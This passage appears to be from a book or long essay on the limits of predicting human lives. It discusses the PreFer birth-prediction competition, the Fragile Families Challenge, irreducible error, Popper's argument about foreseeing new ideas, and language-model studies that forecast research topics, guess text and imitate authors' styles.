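A Dutch competition called PreFer, short for "Predicting Fertility", gave both sides of this dispute a fairer test. Teams predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, in the next three years. The competition had one clearly defined outcome, a very large set of records, a good survey, and many teams using old and new methods. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

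In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams worked with a national survey that asked people about their families, work, health, money, personality and values for up to 13 years. The survey contained more than 30,000 variables, but the outcome was known for only 1,382 people, and the organisers held back 395 of them for the final test. In the second phase, 12 teams worked with government registers on nearly six million people. The registers cover income, education, housing, marriages and moves, and link each person to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and former classmates. The teams trained their models on about four million people, and the organisers tested the models on more than a million others.

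| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share who had a child (base rate) | 15% | 22% |
| F1 of a baseline with age, sex, partner, children and education | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |

In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 150 will have a child, the register scores imply that the best model would pick out about 175. About 96 of those would have a child and 79 would not, and the model would miss the other 54 people who will have one. The survey model had a much lower rate of false alarms. About 88 of the 395 people in its test had a child. The model picked out about 64 people, of whom 58 had a child, and missed the other 30.

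Both models' F1 scores were three times the demographic baseline's, partly because F1 depends on the cutoff for predicting a child. The baseline predicted a child only for people whose estimated chance was above 50%, which is rare when 15% of people have one, so it found just 12% of the future parents in the registers. Several teams, including the winners on the register data, lowered this cutoff to get the best F1. R², which doesn't depend on a cutoff, rose from 0.15 to 0.35. Overall accuracy was 87%, compared with 85% for predicting that nobody would have a child.

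### Comparing the survey with the registers

Predictions from a survey of 1,382 people had a higher F1 score than predictions from the records of a whole country, but the scores aren't directly comparable. F1 goes up with the base rate, and the survey's base rate was too high because many people dropped out between 2021 and 2023. The researchers knew the outcome for people who had a child before dropping out, but they couldn't tell whether the other dropouts had a child later. They excluded the others, so parents made up too large a share of the remaining sample.

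In the test, the register model found 64% of future parents and wrongly flagged about 9% of everyone else. If those rates held but 22% of people had a child instead of 15%, its precision would rise to about 67% and its F1 to about 0.65, even though it would be no better at telling future parents from other people.

To correct for this, Sivak and colleagues first looked up the missing outcomes in the registers, which lowered the base rate in the survey's training data to 15%. The best survey model, retrained on this larger group, had an F1 score of 0.68. They then removed parents from the test group until its base rate was also 15%, and the score fell to 0.63. Because the test group was so small, the true score could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69, so judging by F1 alone, the survey's lead over the registers' 0.59 could be due to chance.

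A better comparison is to score both models on the same people, which the researchers could do by linking the survey to the registers. The survey model, trained on about a thousand questionnaires, predicted better than the register model, trained on four million records. Their average squared errors were 0.09 and 0.12, a difference larger than chance would easily explain. The register model was at a slight disadvantage because it had learned from the whole population and not from the kind of people who answer surveys.

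The registers also contained a small leak of the kind described earlier. Statistics Netherlands works out which unmarried couples live together partly from whether they have a child together, so a birth in early 2021 could affect how a household was recorded for 2020. The leak could have helped predictions for only 0.6% of the people in the test, and leaving them out lowered the best score from 0.59 to 0.58.

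### More people and newer models

If the Challenge failed because 2,100 families were too few, models trained on many more people should do much better. In PreFer, Sivak and colleagues tested this by retraining the best register model on random samples of different sizes and scoring each version on the same test group. The model scored 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey had and 0.59 when trained on the full four million, but the gains beyond about 100,000 people were marginal. For the best survey model, gains leveled off after about 1,000 people.

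Sivak and Stulp (2026) conclude in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* that a lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy. This seems right for models like these, which learn from about a hundred variables. A method that uses far more detail from each life might need data on more people before its accuracy levelled off.

One experiment also suggests that training on very large samples can improve survey-based forecasts. When the researchers gave the survey model the register model's forecast for the same person as an extra variable, its F1 score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. They then repeated this with register models that used only the information the survey also contained. Forecasts from models trained on 1,600, 50,000 or 500,000 people didn't help, but training on nearly four million people raised the score to 0.65. The rest of the gain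 came from variables that only the registers have. However, all these scores come from fewer than 400 people, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance.

The newer types of model did no better than the old ones. The winning model in both phases was a collection of decision trees, which social scientists can run on an ordinary computer. For the registers, the winning team hand-picked about 100 variables they thought would matter and left the software's settings at their defaults.

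One competing model, a transformer much like life2vec, learned general patterns from about 19 million life sequences before its developers trained it to predict births. It scored 0.57, as did a model that added the average characteristics of each person's neighbours, relatives and colleagues.

So did a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its team turned each person's register entries into a "book of life", about three pages of ordinary English, and trained the model on these books. But each book also included one sentence with a decision-tree model's forecast. The team reports that the score was mainly due to that sentence, and the language model did worse without it.

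This result leaves open how well language models could do. Llama 3.1 is small and old by now, the team had limited time on the secure supercomputer where the registers are kept, and three pages hold only a fraction of what the registers contain about a person. LifeSentence, which started from a model three times as large, did beat decision trees, though on a different task. PreFer does show that describing a life as a sequence isn't enough by itself to give an advantage, even with millions of lives to learn from.

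The best models also failed on many of the same people. All five top models missed 21% of the people in the register test who had a child. Averaging the models or feeding their forecasts into another model didn't raise the score. If the errors had been random and specific to each method, combining the models should have cancelled some of them out.

The best register model's recall, the share of actual parents it identified, was highest for births in the first months of 2021 and fell steadily over the three-year period, with the steepest drop early on. Couples who will have a baby in a few months have often already married, moved or done something else that appears in a register, while those who will have one in three years may not have decided yet.

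### Asking people what they intend

The survey asked people whether they thought they would have children, or more children, and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. No register contains this information. Sivak and colleagues combined the two answers into one variable with nine categories, such as "within one year", "in four to six years", "doesn't expect any" and "already pregnant". They then fitted a simple regression using only this variable.

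The regression on two questions scored 0.64. Over months of work, 41 teams submitted 69 models for the survey, and only 38% of those models scored higher. The best one, which could also draw on the survey's other variables, reached 0.76. Among the 395 people in the test, the regression and the best model each picked out about 64 future parents. The regression was right about 48 of them and the best model about 58.

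The best register model scored 0.59, or about 0.65 after adjusting for the survey's higher base rate as above. So a one-line method trained on what fewer than a thousand people said about their plans predicted births about as well as a model using the official records of four million people.

The other survey variables could not make up for missing answers about intentions. When the researchers removed the intention variables from the best model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Another team's model, which used all the available variables from 2017 to 2020 and found patterns in them automatically, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. If intentions could be worked out from someone's age, income, relationship and values, these scores should have fallen much less.

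Part of the explanation is trivial, since people who are already expecting a baby say so and most of them will have one. But a person who isn't pregnant can also take into account things that rarely leave a record, such as what her partner wants, whether they have started trying, and how she feels about the cost. Sivak and colleagues suggest that stated intentions sum up many such factors. Her answer is also partly a plan, because she can act on it.

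The result fits the findings on digital twins, where one relevant answer was also worth more than hundreds of answers about other things.

Intentions are an imperfect guide, however. The researchers also tried predicting a child for everyone who hoped to have one within three years and for nobody else. This scored slightly lower, at 0.62, because people who said three years were much less likely to have a child in that time than those who said one or two. Some may have put off trying, and others may have been hoping to find a partner first. Of the 337 women who had partners and didn't expect another child, 12 had one. Even the best model, which used people's intentions, missed a third of the parents, and a simulation of chance in conception and pregnancy suggests that it explains only part of the gap.

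Asking people what they intend also works only for some outcomes. Most people decide, at least in part, whether to have a child, and they have no reason to fear answering a survey honestly. A job applicant asked the same question by an employer might answer differently. For most of the outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, there is no useful question to ask, since hardly anyone intends to be evicted or to lose their job.

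## Whether poor predictions show that people are unpredictable

The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge invite a larger conclusion, that people's lives are unpredictable and better methods won't help. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many able teams tried to predict life outcomes, using rich data and a wide range of methods.
2. All of them did poorly, and they made their worst errors on the same people.
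3. So the limit lies in people's lives, not in the methods.

In their review of complex systems, Xu and colleagues take the similar errors of so many teams as a sign that some individuals are hard to predict with any algorithm, and they call this "an intrinsic limitation". Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) were more careful about their own Challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They wrote of practical limits to prediction in some settings, and pointed out that they had studied six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of families.

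### Did the teams have what they needed?

The first half of premise 1 is well supported. The organisers received 457 applications and 160 valid entries, which ranged from ordinary regressions to machine-learning methods that social scientists rarely use, so one researcher's oversight can't explain the result. Careless data preparation probably can't either. Cantrell and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours cleaning the same data, far more work than they think any team did during the Challenge, and their models scored about the same as the winning models.

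The claim that the data were rich is more doubtful, because the teams had about six times as many variables as families to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and knew that only those variables and pairs of them mattered, the model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate. The organisers had also left out all genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons.

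The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that the Challenge could reveal a limit on predictability only if its survey included everything relevant. The models would also have to be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. They think the Challenge had a good variety of models, but that the small number of families and the gaps in the survey leave the conclusion that there is such a limit unsupported.

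They also doubt that the result carries over to other people, because the families in the study were poorer than average and fifteen is a volatile age. They cite a study of Americans in their forties in which R² for hourly wages reached 0.53, although total income and employment were still hard to predict.

### Errors on the same people

Premise 2 is true and seems to be the best evidence for the conclusion. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of a prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

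But models that use the same weak information will also fail on the same people. Suppose 6 families in 100 will be evicted, and nothing in the data helps identify them. A sensible model gives every family a 6% chance of eviction. Its squared error is 0.0036 for each of the 94 families that keep their homes and about 0.88 for each of the six that don't. Every team will make its worst errors on those six, whatever method it uses.

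The same pattern of errors would appear whether a lottery decided the evictions or they all depended on one fact that the survey didn't ask about, such as whether the landlord was about to sell the building. The pattern therefore can't show which explanation is right. The Challenge results look much like this example. The families with the largest errors were mostly those far from the average, and for eviction, job loss and job training they were the families that experienced the event.

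The teams also learned from the same 2,121 families. If that sample happened to include few children who did well at school despite a chaotic home, most methods would underestimate how well such children do. So even learning error can lead every team to mispredict the same people.

In the Dutch competition on births, the five best register models all missed the same fifth of the parents. Sivak and colleagues found that the survey model did better on these people, largely because they had said whether they wanted a child. At least some of the register models' misses therefore happened because the registers lacked information that was easy to get by asking, rather than because people's lives were unpredictable.

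### Splitting the error

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much of the error is irreducible and how much is learning error. For squared error the two add up exactly:

expected squared error = (average variance of outcomes among people with identical records) + (average squared gap between the model's forecast and the true average for people with that record)

The first term is the irreducible error, and the model's forecast doesn't appear in it. The second is the learning error.

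Suppose exactly four children have the same record up to age 9, and their grade averages at 15 turn out to be 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. A model has to give all four the same forecast. The best choice is their average, 3.0, which misses by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean squared error is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.625, and no method can do better with this record. Now suppose the model hasn't learned the exact average and forecasts 3.2. The mean squared error rises to 0.665. The extra 0.04 is learning error, the square of the 0.2 gap between the forecast and the true average.

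Now suppose the survey had also asked whether an adult outside the home helps the child with school, and that only the two children with the best grades would have answered yes. The best forecasts are now 3.75 for those two and 2.25 for the other two. Each forecast misses by 0.25, and the irreducible error falls from 0.625 to 0.0625, although only the prediction task has changed and the children and their grades are the same.

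More questions can make predictions worse, though, because each one divides the families into smaller groups, and a model needs enough families in a group to learn its average. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if all 12,942 variables were yes/no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Asking more questions therefore reduces the irreducible error but may raise the learning error, which is the only one of the two that surveying more families reduces.

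Practically no two families in the Challenge had identical records, so researchers could not measure the irreducible error by comparing them. They could measure it for gambles because about 180 students had priced each lottery. For grades, the best R² of 0.19 leaves 81% of the variation unexplained, and we can't tell from that score how much of the 81% is irreducible.

### Asking the families

Lundberg and colleagues therefore went back to 40 of the families and asked what had happened. The families came from three cities, and the models hadn't learned from their data. The researchers deliberately included the children whose grades had turned out furthest above or below the best team's forecast, and some whose grades were close to it. They carried out 114 interviews with 73 people. Two researchers took part in each, and the one who led it didn't know the child's grades.

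Some predictions missed because of events after the records ended. After Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella, with nobody really looking after her, began to struggle at school. A much smaller change affected a boy called Charles. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but in the term the survey asked about, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, and the forecast was 3.15. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and he reported getting As in later years.

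Other misses came from things the survey could have recorded but didn't. When Lola was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school, and later converted their basement so she and her mother could move in. Lola's average was 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04.

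Sometimes the survey did ask about a relevant problem, but its answer choices were too coarse. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and a mother who sometimes threw her out or called the police. Many children who gave that answer probably had much milder problems, but a model receives the same answer for all of them. The forecast for Hennessey was 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

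These sources of error need different remedies. A better survey might have helped with Lola and Hennessey. Only a shorter time horizon would have helped with Bella, since a forecast made after her father's death could have taken it into account. The error for Charles came partly from how the study defined the outcome, since an average over several years would have been easier to predict than one bad term.

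The interviewers found no small set of questions that would have helped much if added to the survey. One boy had a wealthy family in another state as mentors. Another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement to support the boy's interest in fitness. A survey question about this kind of help from a landlord would be useless for nearly every other child in the study.

The interviews are weak evidence about causes because once people know how a child's life turned out, they can usually find something in it that seems to explain the outcome. Other children in the study presumably also lost a parent but kept their grades up, and the interviews can't show how many. They are good evidence of the kinds of things that records leave out, but not of how much of the error each kind explains.

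### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a similar problem in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula may be excellent and its forecast correct for professors in general, but its data don't include the broken leg, so the forecast for this professor should be much lower.

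Meehl himself thought that people are far too quick to take this as a reason to favour human judges, who can notice broken legs, over formulas, which can't. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies that compared the two on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the human judges were clearly better in 8. In most of the studies, the judges had all the formula's information and more.

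In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students, and so did a formula that used only aptitude scores and school grades. The counsellors had those too, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

A broken leg is an unusual fact because anyone can see that it settles the matter. Most extra facts about a person may or may not matter, and the judge has to guess how much. The 136 studies suggest that decisive facts are either rare or hard to recognise in advance. They don't show that the extra information was worthless, because nobody knows how well a formula would have done with it.

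### Irreducible given what?

Yan and Rahal, two Oxford researchers, argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2025) that error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information. They distinguish *epistemic* error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from *aleatoric* error, which comes from real randomness and would remain if we knew everything else. Epistemic error can come from badly chosen models, badly measured outcomes, or information that is missing or badly measured. The error caused by leaving Lola's helpful neighbour out of the survey is epistemic, although it counts as irreducible on the teams' task.

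They argue that nobody can therefore know whether the ceiling has been reached. We would have to be sure that no better measurement or model was possible, and we don't know what data people will be able to collect in future. Until recently, for example, nobody could measure on a large scale the chemical marks that influence which of a person's genes are active.

They are right about the logic. Although a high score on unseen people shows that an outcome is predictable, a low score shows only that nobody has predicted it well so far. This refutes the argument at the start of this section, at least if "the limit lies in people's lives" means that no data could ever help.

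The disagreement with Lundberg and colleagues is smaller than it looks, though, because their definition already ties irreducible error to the task, and they say the way to reduce it is to change the task. The two sides differ mainly in what they expect. Lundberg and colleagues think low predictability will be the norm for life outcomes, except over very short periods or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide. Yan and Rahal say life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future.

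Nothing in the evidence so far suggests that better data would make predicting people's choices trivial. In the Dutch competition, training on four million people instead of about a thousand improved the forecasts only modestly. Future data could be of a completely different kind, but one could say this after any number of failures. That makes the optimistic view impossible to refute without giving any reason to believe it.

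Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a weaker conclusion, which seems about right. They argue that with the data researchers typically have, forecasts of many life outcomes will beat chance but are very likely to be poor overall, particularly for young and marginalised people. This conclusion concerns forecasters and their records as much as people's lives, but it would still matter to a welfare agency that has to make decisions this year.

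### A computed ceiling for births

For some outcomes, scientists understand part of the mechanism well enough to estimate how much depends on chance. Sivak and colleagues did this for births by simulating a world in which they knew everything that affected the outcome except luck.

They started with 1,231 real women from the Dutch survey, and used their ages, whether they had a partner, and whether they wanted a child within three years. By copying these women at random, they created one simulated population the size of the survey and another of 500,000 people to stand for the registers. They then applied these rules:

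- Women without a partner have no children.
- Women with a partner who want a child try every month. Each has a monthly chance of conceiving, which the simulation draws at random from published estimates and which declines with age until she becomes sterile. Some pregnancies end in loss, at rates that depend on age.
- Women with a partner who don't want a child have none, except for a few, picked at random, whose contraception fails.

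Finally, they trained a simple regression on some of the simulated women, using age, partner and intention, and tested it on the rest. No other factor affects the outcome in the simulation, so any remaining error is due to chance.

The best possible F1 depends on how many births come from failed contraception. If the share is 1%, the best possible F1 is about 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, and if failed contraception caused all of them, these figures would fall to 0.86 and 0.88. In addition to every 1,000 planned births, there would be about 10 that nobody could foresee at a 1% share and about 205 at 17%.

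Both ceilings are high because three years is a long time. To have a baby within 36 months, a couple has to conceive within about 27. If their chance is 20% each month, the probability of failing every month is 0.8^27, or about 0.2%. Even at 5% a month, it is only 25%. Luck affects the month in which a baby arrives much more than whether it arrives within three years. Yan and Rahal also treat "when" someone will have a child and "whether" they will as different problems, with different amounts of randomness.

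The best scores on real data were 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers. The chance events in the simulation can't account for the whole shortfall from a perfect score, but for the survey they may account for much of it. They account for about a quarter of the survey model's shortfall if the ceiling is 0.94 and more than half if it is 0.86. To reach the ceiling, the survey model would have to find 83% to 99% of the parents instead of 66%, without raising more false alarms. Over the whole competition, the teams' best recall rose by only eight percentage points.

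Part of the gap exists because the simulated women are much simpler than real ones. They never change their minds, their partners always agree with them and never leave, and those who want a child start trying at once and don't give up. Real couples may wait for a bigger flat or separate. The simulation also uses fairly high estimates of the monthly chance of conceiving, so Sivak and colleagues believe the true ceiling is lower than their estimate.

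One of their assumptions may instead overstate the role of luck. Some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as why one woman conceives more easily than another of the same age, may depend on genes or the environment, and better data could capture it. They doubt that better data would help much in practice, since a forecaster would also need to know what was happening in a particular cycle or cell.

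The simulated forecaster has information about what each woman wants, which no register contains. The ceiling of 0.88 to 0.96 therefore applies to a forecaster with more information than any of the register teams had. The ceiling for predictions from registers alone must be lower, and nobody has calculated it.

The simulation separates out one kind of chance. The rest of the error is a mixture of ignorance and other kinds of chance. If a model fails to predict that a couple will separate in 2022, it is hard to say whether ignorance or chance caused the error. A friend might have seen the separation coming in 2020, or even the couple might have had no idea then.

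### Laplace's intellect

Yan and Rahal begin their article with a passage by the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse it all. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". This reflects determinism, the view that the state of the world at one moment fixes everything that happens later.

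If determinism is true, there is no aleatoric error, but people may still be unpredictable from a record. Laplace's intellect works from the complete state of the world, which a forecaster doesn't have. The grades of the four children with identical records could be fully determined by things that happened to them, and the irreducible error would still be 0.625 because those things aren't in the record. Small unrecorded differences can also grow into large ones, so a nearly complete record may not give a nearly perfect forecast.

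Real randomness wouldn't make prediction hopeless either. A forecaster could still score around 0.9 on the simulated births, which involve a lot of luck. How well we can predict someone depends on how much of the relevant information is in the records, and that can be a lot or a little whether or not determinism is true.

Even Laplace's claim about the intellect may be too strong. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), physicists are exploring theoretical systems whose future even an all-knowing being could not know. Whether human lives are anything like those systems is an open question, but forecasters run out of information long before the answer would matter. If determinism is true, the causes of Bella's father's death may already have been in place when she was nine. To forecast her grades from them, the researchers would have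 needed to know about his health, or perhaps the movements of a stranger he had yet to meet, and how her mother would cope with his death.

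## Open-ended and creative choices

*Open-ended choices* have no list of options fixed in advance. Nobody can list everything a novelist might write next or every idea a researcher might try. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge forecast evictions poorly, but they at least knew the possible outcomes, because a family either loses its home or keeps it.

Forecasting a choice usually requires a list of the options. A model of grocery shopping, for example, uses earlier baskets to assign a probability to each product in the catalogue. These probabilities sum to 1, so anything outside the catalogue gets a probability of zero. Forecasters can add a "something else" option, which lets a model predict that a phone user will go somewhere new or that a shopper will try a new product, but not which place or product. If the model were predicting what a novelist will write, "something else" would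 be right nearly every time but would give no information about the writing.

### Giving a probability to any sentence

Language models get around the missing list by breaking text into small pieces, called tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. One of the models that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested has 100,278 of them. After any opening, the model divides a probability of 1 among all the tokens that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

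P(passage) = P(1st token) × P(2nd, given the 1st) × P(3rd, given the first two) × …

A language model can treat an open-ended choice, such as what to write in a letter, as a long series of choices from a fixed list. If the letter begins "The dog ate my", the model might give "homework" a probability of 0.5, "slippers" 0.1 and "accordion" 0.00001. The forecaster can then score the model on whatever the writer wrote, even "accordion", without having thought of it beforehand.

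This gives the probability of a particular wording, though, not of the idea it expresses. A novelist can write the same plot in countless ways, and the plot's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings, which nobody can calculate. To test a forecast of an idea, someone has to judge whether two differently worded descriptions describe the same idea.

### The argument that nobody can foretell a new idea

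Some philosophers think that forecasting new ideas is impossible in principle. The best-known version is Karl Popper's, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). An article in Mises Wire restates it in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

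The article calls the second premise the key step. Popper defended it by arguing that if we could foresee today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would have to do the work that leads to the result, and the result would then no longer be in the future.

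Alasdair MacIntyre turns the argument into a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue*. A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. The reasoning is:

1. To predict a particular invention, you have to say what it is.
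2. To say what it is for the first time is to invent it.
3. So nobody can predict an invention while it is still to come.

The first premise is true only of the most detailed predictions, so the argument rules out only those. The man could have predicted that within ten years someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. That is a real prediction, since it could turn out false, but it doesn't describe a wheel. If he had added that the loads would move on something that rolls, he would have described part of the invention.

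The second premise holds for some inventions but not others. People described journeys to the moon centuries before anyone could make one, because the hard part was the engineering. MacIntyre has in mind radically new concepts, where most of the difficulty is in understanding the idea, and for those the premise seems right.

Even then, the conclusion applies only to the first time anyone has the idea. Someone forecasting whether a particular person will have it may already know it. A teacher who knows a proof can foresee that a good pupil will find it. The same can happen with an idea that is new to the world. In 1856 Charles Darwin explained natural selection, which he had not yet published, to the geologist Charles Lyell, who urged him to publish before somebody else reached the same idea. Two years later Alfred Russel Wallace, whose earlier work Lyell had read, sent Darwin an essay describing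 natural selection.

Popper's argument that a predictor cannot foresee its own results has the same gap. It does not rule out a predictor foreseeing the results of someone who knows less.

The philosophical argument is weaker still when predictions are probabilities. A language model assigns some probability to every string of words, including a full description of an invention nobody has thought of. This doesn't amount to inventing it, because the model hasn't singled out that string from the others. So even a radically new idea can have a probability in advance, though the argument can't establish whether that probability is large enough to be useful.

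### Forecasting what researchers will try

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely language models could predict the titles and abstracts of AI papers that appeared between October 2024 and September 2025. For each target paper, the model received the titles and abstracts of the few earlier papers that had most influenced the target, and wrote a predicted title and abstract. A second language model scored their similarity to the real ones from 1 to 10.

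| What the researchers compared with the real paper | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same field | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, picked at random | 4.31 |
| GPT-5's forecast from the influential papers | 5.64 |
| The same, with the authors' own earlier papers added | 5.72 |
| The real abstract, reworded | 10.00 |

GPT-5 beat the sensible baseline of repeating one of the earlier papers by 1.33 points. Access to these authors' own earlier writing added only 0.08 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty in the scores.

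Some forecasts came much closer than the average. In one paper, researchers found a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates when a question can't be answered from the text provided. A system built on GPT-5, with access only to earlier literature, proposed finding "Answerability Directions" and using them for the same purpose. The proposal scored 9 out of 10. This is close to what MacIntyre's story seems to rule out, since the system described the idea in detail and other people had reached it independently. But the system was given the authors' identities and the six papers they would build on, and choosing what to build on is a large part of having an idea.

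Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, showed models a field's papers up to a certain date and asked for five ideas. A language model then compared those ideas with papers from roughly the next four months. Across 624 tests on 52 topics, at least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched a later paper in 49% of tests when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 95% with the summary.

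The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. The Qwen2.5 models' ideas were judged broader than GPT-4.1's in an assessment that ignored what happened later. Each idea was compared with an average of 313 later papers, so a broad one had many chances to match. Li and colleagues can't say how much of the lead comes from breadth. Their test also measures whether a model can predict what anyone in a field will pursue, which is easier than predicting what one researcher will do.

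### Guessing the next letter

Writing is easier to study than ideas because the forecaster can check each predicted word. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Claude Shannon, 1951) describes a game in which a person guesses an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each mistake, the player learns the correct letter and moves on. In one passage of 129 characters, including spaces, the player guessed 89 (69%) correctly.

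When a player guessed a text letter by letter, most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could go in more directions. In the phrase "red carpet", the player missed the C and then got every remaining letter. Knowing more of the preceding text also helped. With no preceding letters, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time, but with 100 preceding letters, the player's first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

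In some of the experiments, players kept guessing until they found the right letter. From the number of guesses they needed, Shannon estimated the entropy of the next letter (the average uncertainty about it) at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the previous 100 letters are known. An average English word has 4.5 letters plus a space, so this is roughly 3.3 to 7.2 bits per word.

These scores mainly reflect how predictable English is. Anyone who reads "red c" in a description of a room can finish the word without knowing who wrote it. Language models now make the same kind of prediction with much longer texts. Scheibner and colleagues found that the models' uncertainty about ordinary web text was still falling after about 10,000 characters, and that a growing share of next tokens became almost certain as the text went on. Poems were harder to predict, and more context eventually seemed to stop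 helping. That may be because poets avoid the obvious word, or because the models had seen less poetry in training.

### One person's next word

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, asked how well a person's past words could predict their next one. They collected the public posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They estimated entropy and an upper limit on predictability with the same methods Song and colleagues used for phone locations.

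Given a user's own earlier posts, the uncertainty about the next word was typically around 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 97 equally likely words from a vocabulary of about 5,000. The average ceiling on prediction accuracy was 53%, but this may be far too high, because if there were 97 equally likely words, the best guess would be right about 1% of the time.

The friends' posts were as informative as the user's own. The researchers extrapolated to a large number of friends and estimated a ceiling of 61% from the friends' posts alone, or 64% with the user's own posts added. They conclude that a platform could in principle profile someone who had deleted their account, as long as their friends stayed.

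But strangers' posts were useful too. When the researchers replaced the friends with randomly chosen users, or with random posts from the same hours, the ceiling levelled off at about 51%. So most of the 61% reflects the English language and whatever people were discussing that day. Only about ten points depend on who the friends are, so the effect of social ties is real but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

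### From the next word to the next paragraph

Someone predicting a novelist's next paragraph before she writes it must get every word right, without the corrections that the player in Shannon's letter-guessing game received after each mistake. If the best guess at each word is right with probability p, given that all the earlier guesses were right, the chance of getting n words right is pⁿ.

| Chance of guessing each word | A 20-word sentence | A 100-word paragraph |
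|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1 in 330,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

The first row uses the Twitter ceiling, which is optimistic. Even a forecaster who guessed nine words in ten correctly, far above that ceiling, would almost never predict every word of a paragraph.

The same calculation can be done in bits, which add where probabilities multiply. At 3.3 bits per word, the low end of Shannon's range, a typical 100-word paragraph carries 330 bits of uncertainty. Even the most accurate possible model would therefore give the paragraph the author went on to write a probability of about 2⁻³³⁰, or 10⁻⁹⁹.

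A model can learn a lot about an author and still assign a low probability to her exact words. Style is whatever recurs across a person's writing, such as sentence length, favourite phrases and how often she uses "but", so a model can learn it from past examples. An imitation can match all of these patterns without sharing a sentence with the next paragraph she writes.

### Recognising an author

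Even a model that is poor at predicting the next word can pick up a style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, holding back one book by each author. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on an author's other books predicted the held-out book best, so the researchers could match every held-out book to its author.

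They stopped training each model at an average loss of 3.0, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 5%, even in the books it was trained on. These very weak predictions were still enough to identify the author, because small advantages, like small uncertainties, add up over a whole book.

The models probably relied on more than style. The method became less reliable when the researchers hid the common grammatical words, and also when they hid all the others, so subject matter and vocabulary helped as well as sentence construction. Eight famous authors are also easier to tell apart than eight people writing about the same subject.

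### Imitating an author

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well language models could imitate 400 ordinary writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then had to write that text in the person's style. A separate program, trained to detect whether two texts have the same author, compared the imitation with the original.

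| Type of writing | Accepted as the same author, with five samples | Accepted with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Online forums | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The news imitations had a high pass rate, but a model given none of the journalist's writing passed almost as often (last column), so the program was probably responding to the subject and the standard style of news. Blogs are a better test because people write more freely in them, and about four in five blog imitations failed.

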